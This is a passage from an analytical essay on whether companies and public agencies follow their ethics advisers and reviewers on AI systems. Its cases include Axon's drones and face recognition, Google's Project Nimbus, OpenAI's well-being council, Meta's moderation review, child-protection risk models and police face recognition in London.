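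Axon never promised to give up armed drones, and in April 2023 it wrote that it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons. That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots for police and soldiers. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* reports that Sky-Hero had already fitted some of its machines with a device meant to disorient people, which is as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. In 2024 Axon bought Fusus, whose software gives police live video from many public and private cameras. Axon told The Markup that it had no Taser drone for sale but was still exploring the idea, mainly for police rather than schools.

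Axon's argument for the drone is a serious one. Using the *Washington Post*'s database of fatal police shootings, the company estimated that officers could have used a better handheld Taser in about 40% of cases, and either the Taser or a drone in up to 72%, so the drone adds up to about 32 percentage points. American police fatally shoot roughly 1,000 people a year. Even if Axon overestimated the benefit tenfold, the drone might save around 30 lives a year.

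But Axon did not share the analysis with The Markup, and the estimate covers only shootings in which a drone might have replaced a gun. It leaves out cases where police would use a drone because it was easy, when they would otherwise have talked or waited. The former members raised this problem in a January 2023 report. They argued that people who see their targets on a screen may use force more readily, and wanted a human to make every decision to fire. Only a trial could show which effect is larger, and the board had voted against one. The four members in the minority may have been right to support a trial, though the manufacturer would not have been the best choice to run it.

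Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Axon calls the council independent, but one of the company's executive vice presidents leads it, and it reviews only "a limited number of products per year". When The Markup investigated a year later, the council had published no reports or operating principles. The old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website, although they are still available through the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon Ai Ethics Board*.

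Axon returned to face recognition on 3 December 2025, when up to 50 officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras that could recognize faces, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The force was the first in the world to test Axon's version. The trial was planned to last one month, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*. In an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, Smith calls it "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch. Friedman replies in the same story that police should not use such a risky technology without a clear indication of its benefits, and that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting.

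The trial did not break Axon's 2019 promise, which was temporary, and face recognition has become more accurate since then. But in 2019 the board had expected to reconsider the question itself, and by 2025 the board no longer existed. On the scale of uptake, the 2019 decision now looks like a delay of almost six and a half years. That is still a large effect for an advisory body, even if the bans and the technology's weaknesses explain part of it.

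### Google's council and DeepMind's reviewers

In March 2019 Google announced an ethics council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight outside members were to meet four times that year and discuss subjects such as face recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before its first meeting.

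The employees had a reasonable complaint, since the council was supposed to consider unfair treatment by AI and some of the people most exposed to such treatment did not trust one of its members. Google also had a reason to want conservatives on a council whose advice would affect people of all political views. It could have consulted its staff before announcing the names, or replaced one member. Instead, it responded to the publicity by ending the whole council, and its products stayed the same.

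DeepMind appointed a panel of independent reviewers for DeepMind Health in 2016, when it was working with British hospitals on a kidney-injury app called Streams. The panel lasted over two years and was chaired by Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. Its members were unpaid, but they had a budget to commission their own investigations and could publish what they found. Their first annual report, in 2017, criticized DeepMind's original agreement with the Royal Free hospital trust for being unclear. In 2018 they pressed DeepMind to explain its business model and its links with Google, and warned that it could gain too much power over hospitals that came to depend on its software.

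In November 2018, five months after the second report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. The company said the panel would end because it had been designed for a British organization and would probably not suit a global one. There is no public evidence that DeepMind was punishing the reviewers, and companies do reorganize for ordinary reasons. But the panel had just asked how close DeepMind Health was to Google, and it disappeared when the two merged. The reviewers had a right to publish, but this did not protect them because their panel depended on a single business unit.

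### Private advice on Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a contract called Project Nimbus to supply cloud computing to Israel's government, including its defence ministry. Before bidding, Google asked the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to assess the risks. BSR's advice was confidential, and the public learned of it almost four years later, when the *New York Times* obtained internal documents. Deccan Herald reprinted that story as *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) adds details from one of the same documents and from a later internal report.

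| BSR's recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Withhold AI and machine learning tools from Israel's military and other sensitive customers | Google did not withhold them, though it had done so in other countries |
| Check that customers use the services as intended | Google expected "very limited visibility" into how they would use them |
| Put Google's AI principles, which then ruled out weapons and surveillance, into the contract | Israel's government did not add them |

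Google negotiated the power to suspend a customer that broke its terms of service or its acceptable use policy, which forbids violating people's legal rights. But a company that can't see what a customer is doing will rarely know when to suspend it. In a later internal report, Google staff also expected that any conflict between the company's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the customer's favour. A lawyer for Israel's finance ministry told reporters that Google could not terminate the service.

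Google says that Nimbus is not meant for secret or sensitive military work connected with weapons or intelligence, and that the ministries agree to follow its policies. The Intercept (2024) disputes part of this, citing contract documents and an internal email that indicate Google's general cloud terms do not govern the deal. When The Intercept sent detailed questions in 2025 about what the company can see and control, Google repeated a statement from the year before.

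The money helps explain why Google signed. Google expected the contract to bring in about $1.26 billion over seven years, including $525 million (42%) from the defence ministry. That was small for a company with sales of $258 billion in 2021, but Google's cloud business was well behind Amazon's and Microsoft's, and Google wanted to win military and intelligence customers. BSR was asking Google to withhold some of its most attractive products from the defence ministry, the contract's largest customer.

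Google may not have been able to follow the first recommendation and still win the contract. The tender's terms allowed customers to use the services for anything that was legal under the laws that applied to them. If Israel was unwilling to change those terms, BSR's conditions amounted to advice not to bid. The documents show that Google's staff had taken the risks seriously and urged the company to seek further assurances. The Intercept reports that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to approve the contract personally with full knowledge of those risks.

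The third recommendation would have become more valuable in February 2025, when Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. If the contract had included the 2021 wording, that wording might have continued to bind the customer.

### OpenAI's well-being council

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of researchers and clinicians to advise it on how chatbots affect people's emotions and mental health. According to its announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), some members had already helped choose which parental controls to build first, and their comments had shaped the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI also said that it remained responsible for its own decisions.

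Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He compared the policy to film ratings and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). His argument has some merit, because adults may lawfully read erotic fiction and many resent a company stopping them. But the timing suggests that OpenAI had not consulted the new council about one of the largest changes in its field.

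When OpenAI briefed the members in January 2026, they unanimously opposed the feature. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* report, says they objected mainly because users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors would find ways around the age checks. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after growing close to ChatGPT, said the feature could turn it into a "sexy suicide coach". By then OpenAI had told the council it would go ahead regardless. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* gives the same account and puts the council at eight members, but it relies on the same *Journal* story.

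Data supported the worry about minors. At one point OpenAI's age-detection system was mistaking about 12% of them for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate could have given up to 12 million young people access to the feature, although many would not have looked for it. OpenAI could reduce the error rate, and adults already get much of this material elsewhere. But better age checks would not address emotional dependence among adults.

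OpenAI postponed the launch in early March, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems. On 26 March it shelved the feature indefinitely. Employees had questioned whether the feature fitted the company's mission, and investors had doubted that the revenue justified the risk to its reputation, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story based partly on *Financial Times* reporting. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexual conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. It was also closing side projects that week, including its Sora video app. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

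The outcome matched the advice, but the advice probably wasn't the main cause. The advisers unanimously objected in January, and OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists the advisers among those whose pushback preceded the decision. The advisers may have had the most effect through the leak. The "sexy suicide coach" remark reached the press between the first postponement and the final one, when investors were worrying about OpenAI's reputation.

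### Counting what Meta did

Meta's response to another BSR report can be tracked recommendation by recommendation for three years, which is rare in this field. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, users complained that Facebook and Instagram were wrongly removing Palestinians' posts. Meta's Oversight Board recommended an independent examination, and Meta hired BSR. The consultants found no intentional bias, but they found that Meta's policies had unintentionally restricted Palestinian and Arab users' freedom of expression and that Meta had left up some posts inciting violence against Israelis and Jews.

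BSR made 21 recommendations to Meta. In *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* (Sissons, 2022), Meta first said it would carry out 10, carry out 4 in part, study whether 6 were feasible, and refuse 1, which was to fund public research on how platforms should balance their counterterrorism duties with their own policies. According to Lawfare, Meta preferred to rely on its lawyers to understand its legal obligations.

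In its final update, Meta (2025) lists 16 recommendations (76%) as "fully implemented" by June 2025. Meta had completed 4 of these before the review and had previously counted them under "no further action".

| Status in June 2025 | Meta's count | Separating out earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented since the review | 16 (76%) | 12 (57%) |
| Already done before the review | included above | 4 (19%) |
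| In progress | 1 (5%) | 1 (5%) |
| No further action | 4 (19%) | 4 (19%) |

Even the 12 items marked "complete" may fall short of BSR's recommendations, because Meta uses that label when it has carried out all or part of what it committed to, and it may have committed to less than BSR recommended. For example, it promised only partial action on a recommendation to give more staff and resources to the channels through which trusted organizations report urgent problems. It then clarified what the channels were for, improved the reporting tools and counted the recommendation as fully implemented.

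Several recommendations also began with the word "continue". BSR advised Meta to continue its work on software that detects hostile speech in Hebrew, and on sending Arabic posts to moderators who understand the dialect. Meta launched its first Hebrew classifier before it published the report. These may have been the right priorities, and outside pressure can stop managers from cutting a project. But recommendations to continue existing work are weak evidence that the review changed Meta's plans.

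Meta finished the Arabic routing system in November 2024, more than three years after the events that led to the review and 13 months into the war in Gaza. Citing higher priorities and limited resources, it dropped two other recommendations, to tell users more precisely how a post broke the rules and to measure hate speech against particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims. In 2022 it had promised to publish how often governments ask it to remove posts that are legal but may break its own rules. It was still building the systems to collect those figures in 2025.

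All three would have given users or the public more information they could use to criticize Meta. The completed items described in the final update mostly concern how Meta handles posts internally. The difference could be a coincidence. Consistent data on government requests is also difficult to gather, but outsiders can check very little without that data.

Human Rights Watch (2023) found that Meta was still wrongly removing peaceful posts in support of Palestinians during the war in Gaza. It blamed flawed policies, inconsistent enforcement and too much reliance on automated tools. In October 2024, 12 organizations told Meta that its follow-through was insufficient, while accepting that it had made "important changes and improvements". In their letter, published in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), they asked for accuracy figures for the new Hebrew classifier. Meta's final update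 has no error rates from before and after the reforms, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 12 completed recommendations made moderation fairer. The war also made moderation much harder, so continued mistakes don't prove that the changes were useless.

### Why some objections worked

The cases differ in how the public learned of the advice and in how much following it would have cost the company.

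| Advice | How it became public | Cost of following it | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon, face recognition | The board published it | Low | Waited more than six years |
| Axon, drones | The board objected publicly and most members resigned | Low in the short term | Paused the school plan but kept exploring armed drones |
| Google, Nimbus | A leak almost four years later | High | Signed without the main safeguards |
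| OpenAI, erotica | A leak about two months later | Uncertain, and investors doubted the benefit | Postponed the feature, then shelved it |
| Meta, moderation | Meta published it | Different for each item | Made many internal changes and dropped or deferred some public reporting |

Commercial interest fits the outcomes best, though the costs here are rough judgements and five cases are too few to support a statistical claim. No company in the table clearly gave up a large, immediate source of revenue because its advisers objected. OpenAI came closest when it shelved its erotica feature, which Altman had suggested would increase growth, but by then the company's own investors were unconvinced.

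The second factor is publicity. Suppose a company expects to gain *G* by ignoring an objection, the objection has probability *p* of becoming public in time to matter, and the resulting scandal would cost *C*. A company that cares only about money will ignore its advisers if *G* is greater than *p* × *C*. For Nimbus, *G* was large and *p* must have looked small because the consultants' report was confidential. For the items Meta dropped, *p* was 1 because Meta announced its decisions itself, but *C* was very small because few people read the third annual update on a 2022 report.

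The formula fits the case of Axon's drones less well. Smith knew that his board published its findings and that most members opposed even a small pilot, so he should have expected a public dispute. He may have misjudged how bad it would be. He may also have believed the drones would save children, in which case he was not making a commercial calculation.

Advice can also work by persuading people, and the 2019 decision on face recognition is the most likely example. Smith repeated the board's ethical and technical concerns in his announcement, and Axon accepted the board's other recommendations. The resigning members also credited the board with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. A company with no interest in the arguments could have found easier ways to look responsible. But persuasion seems to have worked best on products that Axon could do without.

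There is no record that Axon's members threatened to resign before the announcement, so the case shows only the effect of actually resigning. The resignations stopped the school plan within days, but members could resign only once, and by doing so they lost their early view of Axon's products, which they had valued because it let them warn the public and legislators. Three years later, when Axon tested face recognition in Edmonton, Friedman had to criticize the trial from outside.

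## What do police forces and welfare agencies do with the reviews they order?

Police forces and welfare agencies don't sell the systems their reviewers judge, so they don't lose sales over an unwelcome review. They also answer to elected politicians, courts and regulators, any of whom may act on a reviewer's objection. But they have reasons to use a system despite objections, because crimes go unsolved and the press blames officials when a child they knew about dies.

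### One philosopher, two child-protection tools

The philosopher Tim Dare reviewed similar tools for New Zealand and for Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. He approved both with conditions, but only the county deployed its tool.

A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist at the University of Auckland, built the New Zealand tool after the Ministry of Social Development asked whether government records could identify children at risk of abuse or neglect. The team recommended a full ethical evaluation before anyone used its model, and the ministry commissioned one from Dare, who worked at the same university. In *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, Dare (2013) concluded that using the model was ethically justified if the ministry addressed his 17 recommendations.

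The team had built and tested the model on the records of 57,986 children whose families had claimed benefits before the child turned two. The model used 132 variables to score each child from 1 to 10, and produced a new score when the family's circumstances changed, such as when a partner moved out. In the test data, 48% of children in the top tenth had a confirmed finding of maltreatment by age five, compared with about 2% of those in the bottom tenth.

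A model like this misses many children and wrongly flags many others. The team's figures imply that about 14% of the children in the sample, roughly 7,900, had a confirmed finding by age five. If the test results held for the whole sample, flagging the top tenth would identify about 2,800 of these children, miss about 5,100, and wrongly flag about 3,000 others.

Dare accepted that the model would make errors and asked how much harm they would do. He did not think rights could settle the matter, because a child's right to protection can conflict with a parent's right to privacy, so he compared the model's benefits and harms with those of the ministry's existing ways of finding children at risk, which also made mistakes. A false alarm does much less harm if it leads to an offer of help rather than a compulsory visit. Dare recommended that families be free to refuse, that only senior staff see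 the scores, and that existing referral routes stay open for children the model missed. He also wanted staff trained not to look only for evidence that confirmed a high score.

Because his brief was limited, he did not check the team's claims about accuracy or assess whether the model was legal. The ministry sent his review to outside experts, and *Downie Review* describes it as "adequate and comprehensive". The ministry commissioned a second evaluation, on the concerns of Māori families. The Ministry of Social Development's *Ethical issues for Māori in predictive risk modelling* describes the tool as only a "theoretical possibility" at that stage.

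In 2014 a new minister, Anne Tolley, received a proposal to test the model. *Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022), a teaching case for public servants, describes it as a two-year observational study in which officials would score newborns and then see which came to harm, without using the scores to intervene. Tolley stopped the study in 2015. She wrote "not on my watch" on the papers and added that children were "not lab rats".

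This counts as "stopped" on the scale of uptake, but no reviewer had recommended stopping. Dare had approved offering families voluntary help, not a study that would watch children without acting on their scores. Tolley's objection was serious, because officials would have held a list of children in likely danger. The study's defenders could reply that these children would still get whatever help existing services offered, and that using an untested score on families has risks too. According to Reimagining Social Work, a blog by social work academics, Vaithianathan said the ministry's decision not to use the tool as intended was unethical.

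### The Allegheny tool

In 2014, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, hired a consortium led by Vaithianathan. The county decided to score children when someone called its child-abuse hotline rather than at birth. This avoided one of the hardest problems with the New Zealand model, which would have scored families that nobody had accused of anything.

A child welfare hotline worker must decide whether to send each report for investigation. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives the worker a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) calls the tool the first algorithm of its type to help with this decision.

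The county commissioned an ethics review from Dare and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of social welfare at Berkeley. *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2019) found the tool ethically appropriate, subject to recommendations that included staff training and continued monitoring. Its main argument was again a comparison with current practice. The county had to screen calls somehow, and if the tool predicted risk better, refusing to use it would also raise ethical problems.

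The county quoted this argument prominently. Officials agreed with the reviewers in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019) and explained how they had built the findings into the tool's design. Hotline staff see the score, but the caseworkers who investigate the family do not, so a high score is less likely to influence their judgement.

Critics doubt that the review was independent. NCCPR, a group that campaigns against unnecessary removals of children, says that calling it independent is "a stretch". Dare had worked at the same university as Vaithianathan, and Vine's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* lists a 2014 paper he wrote with her and another colleague. He published his reasoning for anyone to check, and these ties don't show that he distorted his conclusions. But the county could predict fairly well what he would say, because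 he had already approved a similar model by the same designer. A review by someone with no ties to her would have been more convincing.

The argument from accuracy also depends on what the tool predicts. It predicts removals, which are decisions by the county and the courts and aren't the same as abuse. If officials watch poor families more closely, they will find more reasons to remove poor children, and the tool will learn that pattern. Virginia Eubanks made this criticism in *A Child Abuse Prediction Model Fails Poor Families*, an extract from her book on automated welfare systems. Erin Dalton, who then ran the county's data office, told her, "We definitely oversample the poor." Dalton added that all the county's data systems were biased but could still help protect children.

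Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere reported in 2022 that the tool alone would have sent Black children for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than for white children. Hotline workers' own decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. The county called the first figure hypothetical because the tool never decides alone. This is a fair reply, but it means that the safeguard is workers' willingness to disagree with the score. This evidence supports Dare's recommendation in New Zealand that the model should not replace experienced judgement.

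Allegheny County paid for an outside evaluation of its family screening tool, which found that the tool modestly improved the identification of children who needed help. The evaluation did not find that screening became more consistent, although the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists reducing variation between staff as one reason for building the tool. The county deserves credit for publishing these reviews and its replies, including a guide to later studies, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models* (2024).

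The county later returned to the idea of scoring newborns with its Hello Baby programme, which uses a model to decide which new parents to offer the most intensive support. Families may refuse. Officials asked two other outsiders, Michael Veale of University College London and Deborah Daro of the University of Chicago, to review it. Veale (2019), in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling*, examined whether the targeting and a planned controlled trial were proportionate, and devoted a section to "function creep", the gradual spread of a tool to uses that nobody reviewed. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains how the county used the advice in *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020). Dare had recommended a similar programme for New Zealand, with voluntary help offered to families at high risk.

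### Face recognition on London's streets

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) tested live face recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Cameras scanned the faces of passers-by, and software compared them with a watchlist, mostly of people wanted by the police or the courts. When the software found a likely match, it alerted officers, who decided whether to stop the person.

The Met let two University of Essex academics, the sociologist Pete Fussey and the lawyer Daragh Murray, watch the last six tests. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, says that the force commissioned their report, but a public research council paid for it. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, praise officers' openness and say that the force turned down none of their interview requests.

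Of the 42 alerts analysed, officers dismissed 16 as not credible. They tried to stop the people flagged in the other 26, but lost 4 of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 8 were the person on the watchlist and 14 were not. The software was therefore verifiably right in 8 of 42 cases, or 19%.

The software was right in between 19% and 67% of its 42 alerts. The range is wide because nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whom officers dismissed or the 4 who disappeared. If all 20 of those alerts were wrong, the software was right 8 times; if they were all correct, it was right 28 times. The true figure was probably much closer to 19%, because some of the dismissed alerts had obvious mismatches of age, sex or race. Newspapers went further than the evidence when they reported that the system was wrong 81% of the time, because that figure counts all 20 unchecked alerts as errors.

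The people checking the software's alerts were unreliable too. They judged 26 alerts credible, but identity checks confirmed only 8. In one test, officers on the street received the alerts on handheld devices. They never rejected a control-room decision to stop someone, but they frequently overruled decisions not to. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene". Requiring a human to confirm each match protects people less if that human is inclined to confirm it.

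Fussey and Murray's most serious criticism was legal. No law explicitly authorized the police to use the technology, the Met had published little guidance on when it would do so, and it had not properly shown that the tests were necessary. They thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the tests unlawful.

### The two error rates

The Met declined a chance to add a reply to the report. After publication, a senior officer said the force was "extremely disappointed with the negative and unbalanced tone" and called the tests successful. The Met put the error rate at 0.1% by dividing the number of false alerts by the number of faces scanned, rather than by the number of alerts.

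Big Brother Watch (2023), a campaign group that opposes the technology, gives figures for both calculations from a later deployment at Oxford Circus. It reports that the cameras scanned about 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one correct one.

| Measure | Six tests, 2018–19 | Oxford Circus, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 34/42 = 81%, counting every unverified alert as false | 7/8 = 87.5% |
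| False alerts as a share of faces scanned | 0.1%, according to the Met | 7/8,600 = 0.08% |

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The low rate is the chance that the cameras will flag a passer-by by mistake, while the high rate is the chance that an alert is wrong, which matters more to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. At Oxford Circus, officers wrongly approached five people, according to Business Insider.

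The rates differ so much because very few passers-by are on the watchlist. If *N* people pass the cameras, *w* of them are on the list, and the system recognizes a listed person with probability *t* and wrongly flags anyone else with probability *f*, the share of alerts that are correct is *wt* / (*wt* + (*N* − *w*)*f*). In January 2020 the Met said that *t* was 70% and *f* was 1 in 1,000, according to Police Professional's *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition*. With 10,000 passers-by, one of them on the list, only about 7% of alerts would be correct. With ten on the list, the share would be 41%. At least 15 of the 10,000 would have to be on the list for most alerts to be correct.

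The Met's measure is useful to engineers, who need a rate that doesn't depend on who is in the street. But a force can make the rate look very small by scanning a large crowd in which nearly everyone is innocent. The Information Commissioner, the regulator in the Royal Free case, suggested looking beyond match ratios and arrest totals to benefits for the public, such as the capture and conviction of a serious offender.

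### How the Met answered its reviewers

Fussey and Murray wanted the live tests to stop until the Met had dealt with their concerns. Six months after their report, the force announced that it would start using the technology in regular operations.

The Metropolitan Police explained its position in its *Equality Impact Assessment*, which examines the policy's effects on different groups. One passage summarizes Fussey and Murray's report in three points: that police forces have begun to set up ethics panels, that human rights law is a useful framework, and that fighting serious crime is usually a legitimate aim. The passage doesn't mention that the researchers had criticized the tests. A later table does mention their concerns about human rights and proportionality. The Met responds that the High Court found South Wales Police's use of the technology lawful in 2019.

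That was a reasonable answer at the time, since a judgment carries more legal weight than two academics' opinion. But the case was already under appeal, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal found the South Wales deployments unlawful. The judges thought the force's policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Fussey and Murray had made a similar complaint about the Met. The judges did, however, reject the argument that the deployments were disproportionate.

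The Met had meanwhile published fuller policies and procedures, which addressed part of the criticism. In April 2026 it won a case brought by the director of Big Brother Watch and a youth worker who said the system had misidentified him. The judges held that the policy gave an "adequate indication" of when the police would use the technology, according to Sky News' *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial* (2026). Fussey and Murray were therefore probably right about the rules in 2019, and the Met could fix them without giving up the cameras. Their report may have encouraged this, but regulators and courts were pressing for it too.

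Another group of advisers got a warmer reception. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime had asked the London Policing Ethics Panel to consider the technology, and the Met accepted all five of the panel's conditions:

- The benefits to the public must outweigh the distrust the technology may cause.
- Evidence must show that it will not bring unacceptable racial or gender bias into policing.
- Each deployment must be necessary and proportionate.
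- Operators must have training and be accountable for their actions.
- The force must maintain strong oversight.

The Met could accept all of these conditions and still deploy the technology, because it would usually judge for itself whether it had met them. The first condition sets no limit on how much distrust is acceptable. In a survey for the panel, 57% of Londoners found police use of the technology acceptable, but 63% of Black respondents and 56% of Asian respondents opposed it.

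The Met was also careless with at least one regulator's opinion. An early version of its assessment claimed that the Biometrics Commissioner, Paul Wiles, "supported the concept" of live face recognition. Wiles publicly denied saying this (Thompson, 2020, *MPS called up on false claim of LFR support*). A later version quotes his actual view, that Parliament should decide whether the police may use the technology.

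### Advice about a threshold

The Met was much more receptive to a study by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's centre for measurement science. The Met and South Wales Police hired the laboratory, with Home Office funding, to test newer software. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how volunteers walked through the crowd at five real deployments in 2022. The team later ran the video against a watchlist that included the volunteers, to see how often the software recognized them. It also ran the video against a watchlist of 178,000 other people, to see how often the software mistook the volunteers for someone on that list.

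The software scores how closely two faces match, and the police choose the score that triggers an alert. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people.

| Threshold | Listed people recognized | Chance of a false alert (178,000 faces) | Volunteers falsely matched | Of whom Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 33 | 22 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 15 | 11 |
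| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 6 | 4 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Black volunteers accounted for 29% of the walks past the cameras but two-thirds of the people falsely matched at a setting of 0.56. Mansfield advised the police to use 0.6 or above where possible. He called the software equitable at those settings because the remaining differences were not statistically significant. But that is weak evidence of equity, since six people are too few to reveal anything but an extreme imbalance. The advice was still sound, because unfairly distributed false matches can do little harm when there are hardly any of them.

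The Met now uses a stricter threshold than he recommended. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a minimum threshold of 0.64, at which the laboratory had found no false matches. In the first four deployments listed, the cameras scanned about 61,000 faces and produced 33 alerts, none of which the Met recorded as false. The watchlists held nearly 17,000 faces, compared with a maximum of 2,401 in the tests that Fussey and Murray watched.

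The record over a longer period is also much better than in 2019. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reports that the Met made 962 arrests after deployments in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts, or 0.0003% of the faces scanned. If each arrest followed an alert, no more than about 1% of alerts were false, so the old argument over whether to divide by faces scanned or by alerts matters less than it did. But eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. The sample is small, though the imbalance is in the direction Mansfield warned about.

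Mansfield's advice was easy for the police to follow. The minimum he recommended, 0.6, was already the software's default, and raising the setting to 0.64 meant that the system missed about six more of every hundred people on the watchlist who walked past. Also, no one had asked him whether the police should scan crowds at all.

### A pause in Essex

Essex Police, a force outside London, paused its use of live facial recognition cameras after a study found racial bias in the software. University of Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 people to walk past the cameras during a deployment. According to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*, the software recognized only about half of those on the watchlist and was significantly more likely to recognize Black people than others.

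These were correct matches, so the software wasn't mistaking innocent people for suspects. But if it identified, hypothetically, 60% of wanted Black people and 45% of wanted white people, Black suspects would be more likely to be arrested for the same offences. A force that checked only for false alerts would miss this disparity.

Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the public learned of the pause in March 2026 from the Information Commissioner's Office. The force said it believed a software update had corrected the problem. By 20 March it had also revised its policies and was about to resume using the cameras, according to Big Brother Watch's *BBC* (2026). On the scale of uptake, this is a delay followed by a change.

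In its equality assessment of February 2026, Essex Police (2026) lists evidence that includes an American government test that the supplier had provided during procurement, an audit by a standards body, the Cambridge study and a review by Fussey. The study that led to the pause had tested the cameras in the street, where the force used them. This supports local testing, since results that a supplier provides during procurement may not show how its software performs in a particular town.

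### The West Midlands committee

West Midlands Police and the area's elected police and crime commissioner set up a standing committee in 2019 to review the force's data projects. Lawyers, technical experts and members of the public examine each project, often more than once as it develops. They can advise the force to proceed, make minor or major changes, provide more information or drop the project. The chief constable makes the final decision. Unlike most company boards, the committee publishes its papers and minutes.

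Its clearest refusal concerned a tool for predicting who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. West Midlands Police led the work, with Home Office funding, as part of a national project. The developers had claimed that up to 75% of the tool's predictions were correct, but they found an error in how they had defined their training data, and without it the figure was below 20%. In the summer of 2020 the committee unanimously refused to support the work in its existing form, *Wired* reported, and the police did not deploy the tool.

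The tool's inaccuracy probably stopped it, rather than the committee's refusal. The developers had found the fault themselves, and a model that is wrong about more than four people in five would have been hard to defend. But they had to explain the fault to outsiders in public papers, which made it much harder to continue with the tool quietly.

More often, the committee changes projects. Its members have asked what officers would do with a risk score, whether stop-and-search records would bring past bias into a model, and how the force would measure the benefits. In a 2024 report, Marion Oswald, a legal scholar who has chaired the committee, and her colleagues found its work valuable but wanted better follow-up once a project was in use. Oswald has an interest in the committee's reputation, but that gives her little reason to invent weaknesses. Without follow-up, neither the members nor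 the public can tell whether officers use a tool the way the committee approved.

### Amsterdam's fair fraud detector

Amsterdam took more care than most agencies to test whether its system worked. Smart Check was a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate for error or fraud. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) reported on it in *MIT Technology Review* after an investigation with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. The model used 15 characteristics, such as whether someone had applied for benefits before, and left out gender, nationality and age. The developers trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations.

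The city spent around €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It also consulted academics and its Participation Council, which represents benefits claimants. The first version of the model wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than others, even though nationality and gender were not among its inputs. The developers reweighted the training data, which reduced the bias in their tests.

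The Participation Council opposed the whole project. Its members objected to treating people who needed help as suspects, and doubted that the model would benefit claimants. The city went ahead with a three-month pilot on real applications in 2023. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. The model also flagged more applicants than the city's caseworkers did, but was no better at finding those who needed investigation. The city dropped the model in November 2023.

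The claimants' representatives had recommended this outcome before the pilot, but the city acted only when it had the results. This was consistent with the city's aims, because it had hoped for fewer and fairer investigations and the pilot showed that it would get neither. The representatives' objection would have applied equally to a model that worked, but Amsterdam might well have kept one.

### Settings, safeguards and refusals

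In these cases, agencies followed advice about settings more often than other advice. Such advice is specific, requires little of the agency, and doesn't affect the decision to deploy. Outsiders can also check whether the agency followed it, since anyone can read the threshold in the Met's log, for example.

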